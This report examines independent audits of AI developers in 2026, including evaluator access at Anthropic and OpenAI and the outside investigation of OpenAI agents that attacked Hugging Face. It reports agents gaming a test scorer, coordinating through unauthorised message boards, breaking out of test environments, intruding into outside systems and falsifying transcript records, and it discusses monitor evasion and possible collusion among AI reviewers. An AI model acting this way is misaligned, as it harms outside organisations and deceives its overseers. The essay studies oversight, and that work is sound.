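OpenAI denies that it punished anyone for raising concerns. In an October 9 statement, printed in full in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, the company said an investigation had found that all three researchers violated clear policies on sensitive information. It also claimed to have found a breach of trust that went beyond what the researchers described. KJZZ reports that OpenAI also claims each of them broke the rules more than once, and that the mishandling wasn't limited to their work with an outside evaluation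 group.

The Hans India's *OpenAI fires three safety researchers over Signal chats* later reported that OpenAI had been looking for the source of a leak about a design feature that could make its Astra model harder to monitor. The company reportedly asked the three researchers to unlock their personal phones and found that some of their chats on Signal, an encrypted messaging app, were set to delete themselves. Korbak said OpenAI told him that he had dealt with a third party through "unsanctioned channels". The researchers deny being the source of the leak. According to Engadget's *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter*, they also wrote in the letter that they had communicated with outsiders in coordination with board members and senior executives.

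OpenAI doesn't deny that contact with an outside safety organisation was part of the case, and Korbak and Balesni don't deny having the contact. They disagree about whether the contact broke the rules and whether the rules were the real reason. OpenAI hasn't published its evidence, so outsiders can't settle either question.

The dismissals could make audits less effective even if OpenAI was entirely justified. An employee who doesn't know exactly what the three did wrong can't be sure which conversations with an auditor are safe, so the obvious precaution is to say less. Wang said she worried that employees would be too afraid to tell auditors "what's really going on". The letter asked OpenAI to set out clearly how employees may work with outside safety organisations. In *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, Mowshowitz considers clear rules an important early test of the company's intentions.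 OpenAI could easily publish them without revealing anything about the three cases.

The researchers also feared that OpenAI would use their dismissal as a pretext to pull back from METR. OpenAI replied that it was finalising contracts with outside assessors, and five weeks later it named four, including METR.

### Anthropic's three tiers

On October 15, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that the company had started giving a METR team employee-like access. Anthropic argued that it couldn't publish everything relevant to its safety decisions, because some of the information would help malicious actors or competitors. Instead, it would show this information to evaluators, who would publish evidence and reasoned conclusions about the risks.

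Anthropic gave six METR employees company hardware, office space, and roughly the same access to internal systems as its own risk assessment teams. They can publish their findings on the company's risks, incidents and practices without its approval. Anthropic can require narrowly defined redactions, but METR may question these in public as long as it doesn't reveal what was redacted. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* adds that Anthropic encourages its staff to share information with the team as they would with colleagues who work on alignment risks. This is almost the opposite of the message Korbak and Balesni say they got from OpenAI.

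METR is the only evaluator with this much access. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* describes a system of three tiers:

- Evaluators in the first tier carry out narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish.
- Second-tier evaluators receive more information and can publish without approval, subject to redactions that they can publicly challenge.
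- The third tier, where METR is, adds employee-like access to similar publication rights.

SecureBio is in the first tier. It is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report, and Anthropic will then consider giving it more access and more freedom to publish. The tiers let Anthropic start working with an unfamiliar evaluator without exposing everything at once. But they give a first-tier evaluator a reason to be agreeable, because Anthropic decides whether to promote it. Anthropic could reduce this problem by publishing its criteria for promotion and stating that the tone of a review isn't one of them.

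News reports differ on whether METR can see customer data, legally privileged information and model architecture at Anthropic. According to CNA's longer report, these are off limits to METR. A shorter CNA report and UA.News describe them as subjects that Anthropic may redact from METR's publications. METR could still use the architecture to reach a conclusion if it were only barred from describing it. Without access, it may have trouble judging how far to trust a model's written reasoning, since some designs let a model do more of its thinking in a form that people can't read. The leak that OpenAI was investigating concerned such a feature.

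### OpenAI's four assessors

OpenAI announced agreements with Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce on November 16. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that California sued the company that week, alleging that the Hugging Face attack was one of 80 incidents showing a "loss of control". OpenAI presented the agreements as support for its commitments under the White House Accord, but Mowshowitz points out that it didn't mention Altman's stronger pledge of September 12.

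Each assessor has a different task. Apollo's study of whether models could secretly work against their developers will examine four claims:

- Training did not reward subversion.
- Strong tests do not bring it out.
- Models have not attempted it during internal use.
- OpenAI could detect the reasoning behind it.

In the first stage, Apollo gets access to selected public and unreleased models, training checkpoints, relevant training data, records of changes made during training, monitoring systems, and the behavior those systems flagged. It also gets computing power for its own tests. On October 1, Apollo Research had called for "persistent, deep access" to verify four such claims. OpenAI's agreement provides much of that deep access, but for only four months.

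METR's main task is to look for misaligned behavior in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run so far, including failures that the company's own tests and monitors missed. It can sample checkpoints, records of the model's attempts at tasks, and monitoring records. METR sets its own priorities within that run and the agreed access. METR and OpenAI have also preliminarily agreed on an assessment of OpenAI's monitoring. But OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that the first task was narrower than METR had proposed in October. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that METR had written that an outside team should ideally have access to code and infrastructure comparable to that of an employee studying similar questions.

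Transluce is reviewing the alignment tests that OpenAI runs after the main phase of training, looking for gaps and possible improvements. Goodfire specialises in interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model as it computes an answer. It will monitor training runs and help fix problems, mainly for OpenAI's researchers, although it will publish some findings. Mowshowitz thinks Goodfire's assignment looks a lot like contract work. It could make OpenAI's models safer, but it is further from an audit than the other three assignments because its main purpose isn't to give outsiders a conclusion about the company.

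The rules on Apollo's reports are unusually detailed. OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential information, even if that information is the evidence for a conclusion, but it may not request a redaction merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how a redaction affects its conclusions. It can't publish information from conversations with OpenAI employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently.

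Suppose an engineer tells Apollo that a team at OpenAI switched off a monitor for a week. If Apollo finds the gap in the logs, it can report the gap. If there are no usable logs, Apollo has to ask OpenAI for a formal statement. If OpenAI declines, Apollo can tell readers that it declined and how this limits the conclusions, but not what the engineer said. This restriction protects OpenAI from rumours and mistakes, but it also makes problems with no written record the easiest to keep out of the report.

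### The two companies' terms compared

The table compares METR's terms at Anthropic with those of OpenAI's four assessors.

| Term | Anthropic: METR | OpenAI: Apollo, Goodfire, METR and Transluce |
|---|---|---|
| Systems | Company hardware and internal systems roughly equivalent to those of the risk assessment teams | Some of the resources that researchers use, such as checkpoints, source code and monitoring systems, depending on the task |
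| Documents | Broad access; reports differ on whether METR can see customer data, privileged information and model architecture | Technical documents and data needed for the task; OpenAI can withhold information from Apollo for technical, security or intellectual-property reasons |
| Internal messages | CNA reports no specific term | No access to internal Slack, according to a critic of the programme |
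| Conversations with staff | Anthropic encourages staff to share information as they would with colleagues | Pre-approved staff for Apollo and Transluce; Apollo must involve OpenAI before a substantive talk with anyone else |
| Approval of assessors | Anthropic chose METR | OpenAI chose the four organisations and in many cases approves each team member |
| Redaction | Narrow categories; METR can dispute redactions publicly | Confidential information; Apollo can explain the effect on its conclusions |
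| Publication | No veto for Anthropic | Apollo will publish two reports, with limits on what it can use from staff conversations |
| Duration | Under way by October 15, 2026; CNA reports no end date | Four months for Apollo |

METR works with both Anthropic and OpenAI, so its terms with each make the fairest comparison. At Anthropic it can examine risks, incidents and practices across the company, while its main task at OpenAI covers one training run. But SecureBio needs Anthropic's permission to publish, whereas Apollo can publish after redactions, so Anthropic isn't more open in every respect. The terms an evaluator gets may depend as much on its standing with a company as on the company itself.

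### Is this "employee-like access"?

Many AI safety researchers say that OpenAI's programme falls well short of Altman's promise. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, told NPR that the assessors had very narrow scopes and that only two of the four seemed to be allowed to talk to employees, who she said help outside researchers find their blind spots. She also objected that none could read Slack, the messaging service where staff discuss their work. Korbak called Altman's phrase "an awkward overpromise that the company wants to quietly walk back". He argued that embedded auditing works only if auditors have an employee's access instead of being hired for a specific job. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* includes both criticisms and OpenAI's reply.

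OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluations exist yet, and that it expected to deepen these relationships over time and share what it learned. It added that assessors can ask to speak to staff who aren't on the approved list and can request statements about things they learn informally. Lama Ahmad, who leads this work at OpenAI, said the company was giving deep access to the tools and models that matter most for assessing timely safety claims.

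The critics are right about the wording, since employees aren't normally limited to talking to colleagues on a list or barred from reading the company's messages. The lack of standards may explain why the four agreements differ, but it doesn't explain why they are narrow, since Anthropic had no standard to follow either when it gave METR broader access a month earlier. OpenAI's other point is stronger, because for some questions checkpoints and records from the largest training run are more useful than general access to the office. An auditor who wants to know whether training rewarded deception may learn more from a sample of those records than from months of Slack messages.

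The restrictions hinder an audit more when the auditor doesn't yet know what to ask. The investigators of the Hugging Face attack had to notice that their data was incomplete before they could request the rest. An assessor with a fixed scope and a list of approved contacts will find it harder to notice such gaps, and may never hear from an engineer who could point them out.

Mowshowitz's view falls between the critics' and OpenAI's. He welcomes the programme because the assessors are credible and OpenAI admitted them voluntarily, but he says it doesn't meet Altman's commitment. He hopes it will lead to the promised access. OpenAI calls this a first phase, so its next agreements will be better evidence of its direction than its statements about the current ones. The assessors could help by publishing which requests for access to staff, systems and documents OpenAI refused.

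### Why did access widen?

Auditors' access widened considerably after the Hugging Face attack. In March 2026, one METR staff member had spent three weeks testing some of Anthropic's monitoring systems. By mid-October, METR had six people with broad access to the company. OpenAI had allowed occasional tests and a six-day investigation, and then agreed to a four-month stay by Apollo. OpenAI's terms came after its chief executive had made a broader pledge.

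This order of events doesn't establish that the attack caused the change. Developers had been letting outsiders see more since 2023, and METR's assessment of four companies began five months before the attack. Without the attack, the terms of autumn 2026 might still have come a year or two later. Other events also took place between July and November, including the employees' letter, the two pledges, the evaluators' letter, the White House Accord and the lawsuit. Reuters notes that the companies were also seeking trillion-dollar valuations ahead of possible stock market listings, which gives them reason both to reassure investors and to guard secrets. Any of these could have made a company more or less open to auditors, and no similar developer went through the same months without them for comparison.

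It is just as hard to say why OpenAI's terms were narrower than the pledge. Altman may have promised more than his company was willing to give, as Korbak believes. Fear of leaks probably played a part, since OpenAI had been investigating a leak only weeks before. Anthropic may also have found it easier to trust METR because METR had been reviewing its risk reports for a year. But METR's work with OpenAI goes back to GPT-4, so unfamiliarity can't be the whole explanation.

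Some evidence suggests that criticism doesn't end an auditor's access. In May 2026, METR wrote that a section of Anthropic's risk report did not adequately support its conclusion, and five months later Anthropic gave METR more access than it gave any other evaluator. OpenAI also signed an agreement with METR after the investigation of the Hugging Face attack had drawn worldwide attention to OpenAI's failures. These cases are encouraging, but they are weak evidence of how a developer would treat an auditor whose findings stopped a launch, because neither company had to hold back a model because of the report.

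## Do audits work better during safety reform after an incident?

Three outside investigators arrived at OpenAI on July 29, 2026, nine days after the company learned that its agents had attacked Hugging Face. OpenAI was already changing how it ran and monitored its models. Auditors who arrive at such a time can influence decisions that the company would otherwise make alone. But the company also has strong reasons to control what they examine, and it has probably already found the most obvious faults.

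### What auditors gain from a recent failure

In the formula for an audit's value, an incident mainly raises r, the chance that the company acts in time. A manager who would normally put off a repair until after the next launch now has to justify the delay to directors, customers and perhaps legislators. Auditors can also get a recommendation into a new safety rule while staff are still drafting it, which is easier than persuading them to change a finished one.

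The company can also find people and money for repairs more easily. After the attack, OpenAI moved staff to security, safety and alignment, and paused reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for deployment. A pause like this lowers c, the cost of the audit, because the audit can't delay training that is already paused.

An incident also shows auditors where to look. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI admitted missing several signs that its models were breaking out of their test environments. When a company overlooks warnings about one set of controls, similar controls elsewhere are more likely to have unnoticed faults.

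### Why the same audit may find little

The chance that a serious *unknown* problem exists (p) may be low for the incident itself, because the whole company is already studying it. OpenAI had worked with outside advisers, including the security company CrowdStrike, since the first days of its response (OpenAI, 2026). Auditors who confirm such a team's findings can reassure outsiders, but they don't find new problems for the company to fix.

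The company may also confine the audit to its last failure. It has a reason to ask about the incident in the news, but less reason to invite questions about weaknesses outsiders don't know about. OpenAI warned that future incidents may not resemble this one, so an audit limited to this one could miss the cause of the next.

Finally, the audit may serve as publicity. In the discussion of *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning* on LessWrong, a forum popular with AI safety researchers, one reader complained that OpenAI got "the positive PR from having an independent investigation" without truly independent scrutiny, and wanted the public to give the company no credit for it. Another thought the investigation was limited but much better than having only OpenAI's own account. Which reader is right depends on what the investigators could see and whether they could have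 contradicted the company.

### Seven questions and three visits

Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt investigated what happened when OpenAI ran ExploitGym, a test of hacking skill, on tens of thousands of agents that were meant to work separately. Many of the agents found a way to exchange messages, and some then attacked Hugging Face.

The investigators and OpenAI agreed on seven questions:

- Which models took part?
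- What instructions did the agents have?
- What did they do, and in what order?
- What were their reasons?
- Did they hide their actions?
- Did they work together?
- Did the test itself encourage the misbehavior?

OpenAI asked for the last question. The first six are similar to questions in a guide to such investigations that METR had already published. The agreement left out three other topics in that guide: whether the incident was part of a wider pattern, whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances, and how training had produced the behavior. The investigators were also not to judge OpenAI's safeguards, its own investigation or its planned fixes.

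The investigators also examined a limited period. It officially ran from June 26 to July 13, but nearly all the transcripts they read came from July 7 or later. The agents had used unauthorised message boards during training since May, and they continued to break into OpenAI's own systems until July 19. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) notes that OpenAI's own report covers events outside the week the investigators focused on.

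The two-day visit grew to six days in total because the investigators kept finding that they had too little evidence.

| Visit | Material | Progress |
|---|---|---|
| July 29–31 | About 80 selected transcripts at first, then about 200 more; all 1.2 million entries from the main message board, late on the last day | A draft without confident conclusions |
| August 5–6 | The same transcripts, with more time to study them | Discovery that the transcripts covered only a minority of the attack |
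| August 15–16 | 1,196 transcripts chosen by a simple search, some of which the investigators already had | A nearly complete record, and evidence that agents had falsified parts of it |

Between the first two visits, the investigators sent OpenAI a proposal for broader data. They said they could also go ahead with the data they had, as long as they described its gaps. OpenAI chose the second option because collecting everything would have taken much longer.

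On the second visit, the investigators measured the gaps. They picked 100 messages at random from the board and looked for the agents that had written them. Fifteen of the messages were about the attack on Hugging Face, and the investigators could trace only three of those to an agent. OpenAI then repeated the exercise with about 300 messages about the attack and could trace only a quarter. It invited the investigators back and gave them a larger set.

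With the new transcripts, Wijk and colleagues traced 93 of 100 messages to the exact action that sent them, and probably found the source of six more. They estimated that the set included a little over 90% of the agents' activity on the board. Any auditor who receives selected records could use this check if they have a second source, such as the message board, to compare them with.

The investigators also spoke in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers, but they could not run the internal model that accounted for about 95% of the activity. OpenAI said it had deactivated and encrypted the model, and that its own researchers couldn't use it either. This was a reasonable precaution after a break-in, but it meant that no outsider could test whether the model would behave differently with clearer instructions or a solvable task. A company could keep such a model secure and still let investigators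 test it by running it on an isolated machine.

### What the investigators found

About 1,200 agents sent more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them took part in the attack on Hugging Face. They often recognised that the attack was outside their task. A search of all the transcripts found only three to six cases in which an agent considered alerting a human, and the agent didn't do so in any of them.

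Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the test was scored, so that they could cheat without failing. Within hours, the agents had worked out how to produce the right answers, but they expected a scorer to also check how they got them. OpenAI's version of the test had no such check. OpenAI's account the same day put more emphasis on agents looking for solutions online, though it also described their concern about the scorer. The difference matters for prevention because blocking access to published solutions would not stop agents that already have the answer and are trying to make it look legitimate.

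The most important finding for other auditors was that in at least 96 transcripts, an agent had made the record show a false result for a command. The examples were small, obvious tests, and the investigators found no sign that agents had used the method to hide anything large, though they could not rule this out. They discovered the falsified results only on the third visit, after an earlier search for deception had missed them. If the investigation had ended after the two planned days, the public report would have relied on these records without warning that some were false.

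This weakens the publicity objection, because the investigators published limits that were awkward for OpenAI and for themselves. The objection still has some force, because OpenAI could redact any non-public information and allowed only 30 direct excerpts from the agents' reasoning in the public report, compared with more than 100 in the private version. The investigators had also agreed not to judge the company's safeguards, so they could not have reached the conclusion most damaging to OpenAI even if they had seen evidence for it.

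### AI models as the auditors' readers

Many of the transcripts were millions of tokens long (a token is a short piece of text, often part of a word), so the investigators searched them with agents based on GPT-5.6 Sol. The agents produced well over a thousand pages of analysis and used about $400,000 of API credits, which OpenAI supplied free. Brundage and colleagues expect an entire audit at the lowest assurance level to cost about that much. Between the first visit and the third, OpenAI also raised the limit on how fast the investigators could use the model tenfold.

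The agents sometimes made basic mistakes. One left out a large amount of data when it made a figure, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. A third described an attack without making clear that it was malicious. In that attack, a different agent had used stolen credentials to propose a harmful change to Hugging Face's private code under an innocent description. The investigators had another agent review the case, and it suggested that the third agent might have overstated the concern, because other agents on the message board had approved the change.

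A more basic problem with choosing Sol was that its own copies made up about 5% of the attackers. The investigators saw no specific case of Sol lying to them, but could not be confident that they would have noticed. A LessWrong reader pointed out that the method would fail completely if models were really conspiring, which is when an investigation would matter most. Mother Jones quotes Greenblatt admitting that the field lacks good ways to understand what large groups of agents are doing.

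But the investigators could not have covered this much material in six days without the AI readers. A better approach would be to have models from at least two developers read the same transcripts, including a few hundred that people had already read. The auditors could then report how often each model missed something, instead of only warning that it might have.

### Which changes came before the report?

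OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (September 2026) gives the dates in this table for the announcement of the training pause and the restart of the largest run. The date by which OpenAI had announced locking away the main model comes from a reader in the LessWrong discussion.

| Date in 2026 | OpenAI's action | Stage of the investigation |
|---|---|---|
| July 5–8 | Closes one security hole, rebuilds the software store that the agents had misused, and restarts its tests | Before the attack |
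| July 19–20 | Begins stopping ExploitGym runs and connects its agents to the attack | Before the investigators' arrival |
| By July 28 | Deactivates the main model and locks it away | Before the investigators' arrival |
| August 18 | Announces a two-week pause in some reinforcement learning | After the third visit; OpenAI had seen several drafts |
| August 26 | Publishes its own report and announces new rules for monitoring, isolation and emergencies | Publication of the investigators' report |
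| August 28 | Restarts its largest planned reinforcement-learning run | Two days after publication |
| September 12 | Pledges to admit embedded evaluators | After publication |
| November 16 | Names four outside assessors | After publication |

The investigators can't have caused the July changes. They may have influenced the August changes, even though OpenAI announced most of its reforms on or before the day of publication, because OpenAI received their first draft on August 1 and further versions on August 2, 7, 13 and 19. According to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, the outside assessment informed the company's own analysis.

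Still, OpenAI had its own good reasons to make the main changes. Its tests after the incident suggested that its current chain-of-thought monitoring system, if it had been running, would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI now requires such monitoring whenever a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools in reinforcement learning or tests. It expects staff who receive the most serious alerts to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

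OpenAI also found that 93% of the tasks the agents discussed on the message board were among 198 that none of its models had ever solved. It has since increased training that rewards models for recognising a broken or impossible task and stopping. The outside investigators also blamed impossible tasks, but OpenAI could have reached this conclusion from its own figures. OpenAI would probably have made most of these changes without the investigation, because they follow from its own analysis and the investigators had agreed not to assess such repairs.

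The investigation had a clearer effect on the evidence. OpenAI repeated the investigators' test of its transcripts and then assembled a much larger set, at least partly in response. The public also received a second account, along with measurements of its gaps. These are benefits, but they are different from making OpenAI's models safer.

The narrow scope also left the public with only OpenAI's own explanation of how it handled an early warning. In late May, one team at OpenAI saw an agent using a message board and reaching the internet without permission. The leaders who handled the security incident on July 5 didn't know about the message board or didn't understand its importance. The tests resumed, and within a few days the agents had rebuilt the board and attacked Hugging Face. Auditors could have asked who knew what in May, why the warning didn't reach the right people, and whether the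 new procedure would have got it to them, but OpenAI's process was outside the investigators' remit.

As far as the two reports show, no outsider had tested the new controls when OpenAI restarted its largest run on August 28. The restart may have been safe, and OpenAI had said it would first validate its safeguards in smaller experiments. But an audit of those experiments would have been more useful in deciding whether to restart than another week with July's transcripts. Auditors could begin on some of the excluded questions only under the November agreements, after OpenAI had made several decisions that the answers could have influenced.

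### METR's inquiry at Anthropic

The attack also led Anthropic to look for similar incidents of its own. After reviewing 141,006 test runs, it disclosed in July that Claude models had broken into the systems of three organisations during security tests. Irregular, an outside evaluation company, ran the test environment, where the models had internet access by mistake.

According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic reports fourth cybersecurity incident with early version of Claude*, the company later found a set of test sessions that its review had missed. These revealed a fourth incident, from January, in which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 entered another company's systems. Anthropic disclosed this on September 9 and said it had engaged METR to investigate the incidents.

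METR's initial agreement with Anthropic was for eight weeks, and the two organizations could extend it. Anthropic promised METR access to employees, who could share confidential information, and to transcripts from outside the incident periods. These terms correct two weaknesses of the OpenAI investigation, the short visit and the narrow choice of dates, and should make it easier for METR to find out whether the incidents were isolated.

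Anthropic examined many runs at a time when it had strong reason to be thorough, and still missed some. This suggests that METR should check the list of reviewed runs against records of computing use before it studies the incidents. Reports so far don't establish whether the inquiry has changed Anthropic's practices. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* describes a more regular system that METR proposed in July. Companies would log every such incident and examine the most serious in depth, and outsiders would do that work or at least review it.

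### Two audits of Facebook

Two very different kinds of outside review followed criticism of Facebook, and enough time has passed to know the later results. In May 2018, under pressure from civil rights groups and members of Congress, Facebook commissioned Laura Murphy, a civil rights lobbyist formerly at the American Civil Liberties Union, to lead an audit of its effects on civil rights. She worked with the law firm Relman Colfax and published two interim reports before the final one in July 2020.

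Facebook made substantial changes during those two years. In March 2019, it banned support for white nationalism and white separatism. The same month, it agreed to stop advertisers of housing, jobs and credit from choosing their audience by age, gender or postcode. It agreed to this second change as part of a settlement with organisations that had sued it, so the change can't be credited entirely to the audit.

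The audit had much less influence on decisions that Facebook's leaders considered central to its policy on political speech. In May 2020, the company left up posts by President Trump that made false claims about postal voting. In their final report, the auditors acknowledged Facebook's progress but called some of its recent decisions serious setbacks for civil rights. Facebook promised to create a senior civil rights role, which it filled in January 2021.

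An audit that lasts through a reform has an advantage over a short investigation. Murphy's team returned with new reports, so it could see both what Facebook promised and what it did when a promise became inconvenient. An auditor who had left after the first interim report, in December 2018, would have missed the decisions of 2020. But staying longer didn't give the auditors the power to reverse them.

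The second review was compulsory. In 2011, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the American consumer protection agency, charged Facebook with deceiving users about their privacy, and Facebook settled. The order, which became final in 2012, required an outside assessment of Facebook's privacy programme every two years for twenty years. Facebook hired the accounting firm PricewaterhouseCoopers.

These assessments did not prevent the Cambridge Analytica affair. Starting in 2014, a researcher's app collected data on Facebook users and their friends, up to 87 million people by Facebook's later estimate. The data reached the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica. Facebook learned of this in December 2015, but PricewaterhouseCoopers' assessment for February 2015 to February 2017 still concluded that Facebook's privacy controls were working effectively. The public learned the scale of the affair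 in March 2018.

In 2019, the FTC fined Facebook $5 billion and changed the rules for the company's assessors, who now had to gather and test evidence themselves instead of relying mainly on statements by management. The change suggests that, under the earlier rules, a company could have a well-documented privacy programme while an assessor learned little about what happened to the data. Those earlier assessments began after a public failure, took place at regular intervals and had the backing of an agency, but these conditions didn't make up for weak methods.

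A social network's privacy programme differs from the controls on an AI agent, and neither Facebook case can be compared with a similar company that wasn't audited. The cases are most useful as warnings about what an audit can leave unchanged even when its timing seems good.

### How long does attention last?

Managers cannot stay in emergency mode indefinitely. *Organizational Oscillation Between Learning and Forgetting* (Haunschild, Polidoro and Chandler, 2015) found that drug companies paid more attention to safety after serious errors, but that this attention later faded. The study is observational, so other changes after an error could explain part of the pattern. Drug companies also develop their products over many years under a strict regulator. The study is therefore a reason to expect attention to fade at AI developers too, but it can't be used to estimate how soon.

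OpenAI may have restarted after a short pause because it had finished its planned work, so the restart isn't good evidence of fading attention. But AI developers plan in weeks and months, and a new launch can soon require the same engineers as a repair, so it would be risky for auditors to assume they have a year.

If attention does fade, auditors should report problems as they find them. As an invented example, suppose they find two faults a month for the six months after an incident. The company has an 80% chance of fixing a fault it hears about immediately after the incident, and this chance halves every three months. If the auditors save all twelve faults for a final report, the company fixes 2.4 of them on average. If they report at the end of each month, it fixes 4.6. A private note to the company is enough for these early reports, and the public report can follow when the evidence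 is complete.

### What to secure early, and what to check later

In the first weeks, auditors should prioritize securing what the company might refuse later. Complete logs come first, since every later audit depends on them, and the OpenAI investigators had to ask repeatedly for theirs. Auditors should also ask the company to preserve the models involved in a form that outsiders can test safely, and to put in writing who can stop a run and who can approve its restart. The company should agree at the same time to a second audit, with a date, a budget and a right to examine the reforms, because six months later it might see no need for one.

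The first auditors should also list the questions they didn't answer. For OpenAI, these would include how training produced the behavior, why the May warning got lost and whether the new safeguards work. A different team could investigate these questions, which would reduce the risk of auditors defending their own earlier conclusions.

The second audit should come once the company has returned to its normal pace, perhaps three to six months after the first, and ideally while it is busy preparing a launch. Auditors would mainly check whether staff follow the promised rules. For OpenAI's 30-minute rule, they could check a random sample of the most serious alerts to see how long each took to resolve and whether staff paused the activity when they should have. If staff had broken the rule in 5% of cases, a sample of 60 alerts would have about a 95% chance of including at least one violation.

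Auditors who reviewed only the alerts would miss activity that the monitors never covered, which was the problem in July. They would also need a full list of the company's training runs and tests, taken from its computing records, to see which ones had no monitor and who approved each exception. They could send one team a harmless imitation of the May warning and check whether it reaches someone with the authority to stop a run.

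## What does competitive pressure do to audits?

A developer is under competitive pressure when delay or disclosure would put it at a disadvantage to its rivals. If it holds back a finished model for another month of testing, some customers will go to a company that didn't wait. If it reveals how it trains its models, rivals can copy the method. This pressure can weaken an audit by making the company give auditors less time, let them tell the public less, and be less willing to act on a finding that would delay a product.

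Competitive pressure tends to lower a (the chance of finding a problem) and r (the chance that the company acts in time) in the formula for an audit's value, while raising p (the chance that there is a serious unknown problem). An audit during a race may therefore be badly needed and still achieve little. Secrecy mainly harms the people who have to decide whether to believe the audit's result, and the formula does not include that harm.

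### Testing time, from GPT-4 to the 2026 models

Testers had up to six months with GPT-4 before OpenAI released it in 2023. *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025) reports that by April 2025, OpenAI was giving staff and outside groups just days to assess its models, including the newest, o3. The article summarizes a Financial Times report that drew on eight people familiar with the matter. The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development* cites sources who said OpenAI wanted faster releases to keep pace with Meta, Google and xAI.

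Short tests can miss dangers. Windows Central reports that testers found dangerous capabilities in GPT-4 two months into testing, so a one-month test would probably have missed them. It also cites a source who said OpenAI sent invitations to the launch party for GPT-4o, a 2024 model, before the safety team had run its tests. If so, the results were unlikely to change the launch date.

The drop in testing time from months to days probably overstates how much scrutiny was lost. In 2023, testers were still working out how to examine a model like GPT-4, while by 2025 they had ready-made tests. Outside testers also had final candidates for o3, but not the final version of GPT-4. A few days with a near-final version can be more useful than months with an earlier one, but not for finding a danger that takes two months to notice.

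The known pre-release tests from 2026 were still short. SecureBio had four business days with Astra, and METR had ten with Claude Opus 5.5. Other testers may have had longer. METR has had more time when no launch depended on its results. In October 2026, it published the results of a three-week attack on OpenAI's system for monitoring its own agents, in which a METR employee and a Redwood Research employee found several new vulnerabilities. METR's study of research at Anthropic took eleven weeks. These projects would have needed more time than a pre-release test anyway, but they suggest that companies will give auditors much longer when this doesn't delay a launch.

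### METR's study of research acceleration at Anthropic

A study that ran from August 12 to October 29, 2026 measured how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own AI research. METR learned a great deal about the company from it, but the public learned much less. If the speed-up is large, dangerous abilities could appear suddenly. METR had complained in May that Anthropic's February risk report overlooked the possibility of a substantial speed-up before AI could do the research by itself.

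thezvi reprints METR's summary of the data it received. The list includes benchmark scores for unreleased models, improvements in training efficiency, the computing power used in different areas, headcount, code output, spending on AI agents and staff surveys. Two Anthropic researchers met the team frequently and did some of the analysis. METR called its access to internal data unprecedented, although Anthropic withheld a few relevant items that it considered too sensitive, and the roughly 15 interviews excluded some topics. METR's side of the work took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

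The main measurement uses the AECI, Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmarks into one score. Since October 2025, the scores of Anthropic's models have risen an estimated 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval: 1.5 to 2.8).

| Basis of the estimate | Speed compared with the earlier rate |
|---|---|
| AECI scores of Anthropic's models | 1.9 (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
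| The same scores under other reasonable choices of analysis | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| AECI scores with other developers' models included | 1.4 |
| METR's overall judgement | About 2, though 1.3 or 3 would not surprise it |

The confidence interval covers only the uncertainty within METR's preferred analysis, so the second row is a useful warning. METR suggests that the lower figure of 1.4 may arise because the index understated Anthropic's earlier models, or because Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than other developers do. The AECI measures tasks whose answers are easy to check, and progress on other work may have been slower.

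METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. It guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current speed-up, but is very unsure of that number. In informal Slack polls, Anthropic employees estimated that the best internal model made them about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR considered the polls very weak evidence, because staff put little effort into their answers and speeding up individuals doesn't speed up the whole company by as much.

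### What readers can no longer check

METR gave Anthropic a full report of about 100 pages. Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information from the public version, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), and it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR could still give its main conclusions, disclose that Anthropic had made redactions, and list which important evidence it could and couldn't discuss.

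Anthropic told METR that the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers." Sam McCandlish, a co-founder who oversees the company's scaling policy, gave a fuller explanation, reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He wrote that the causes of the speed-up were commercially sensitive, and that publishing them might show other companies how to go faster, which would worsen the risks that concern METR. He accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check.

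The safety reason for the redactions is serious, because if METR is right that faster research is dangerous, publishing instructions for speeding it up could add to the danger. But Anthropic's commercial interest in staying ahead of OpenAI favours the same redactions, so readers can't tell from the stated explanation which reason decided any particular one.

The loss of information is most serious for METR's forecast. METR saw no convincing evidence that limits on algorithms, computing power or data would stop further progress within 12 months, but wrote that its view of these limits changed several times as it received more detail. According to thezvi, Anthropic redacted the analysis of the limits, so readers can't see what changed METR's mind or judge whether more data would have changed it again. Much of the hidden evidence also had several plausible interpretations, and the METR staff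 who worked on the study disagreed with each other. METR concluded that the public had to rely on METR's judgement more than was ideal.

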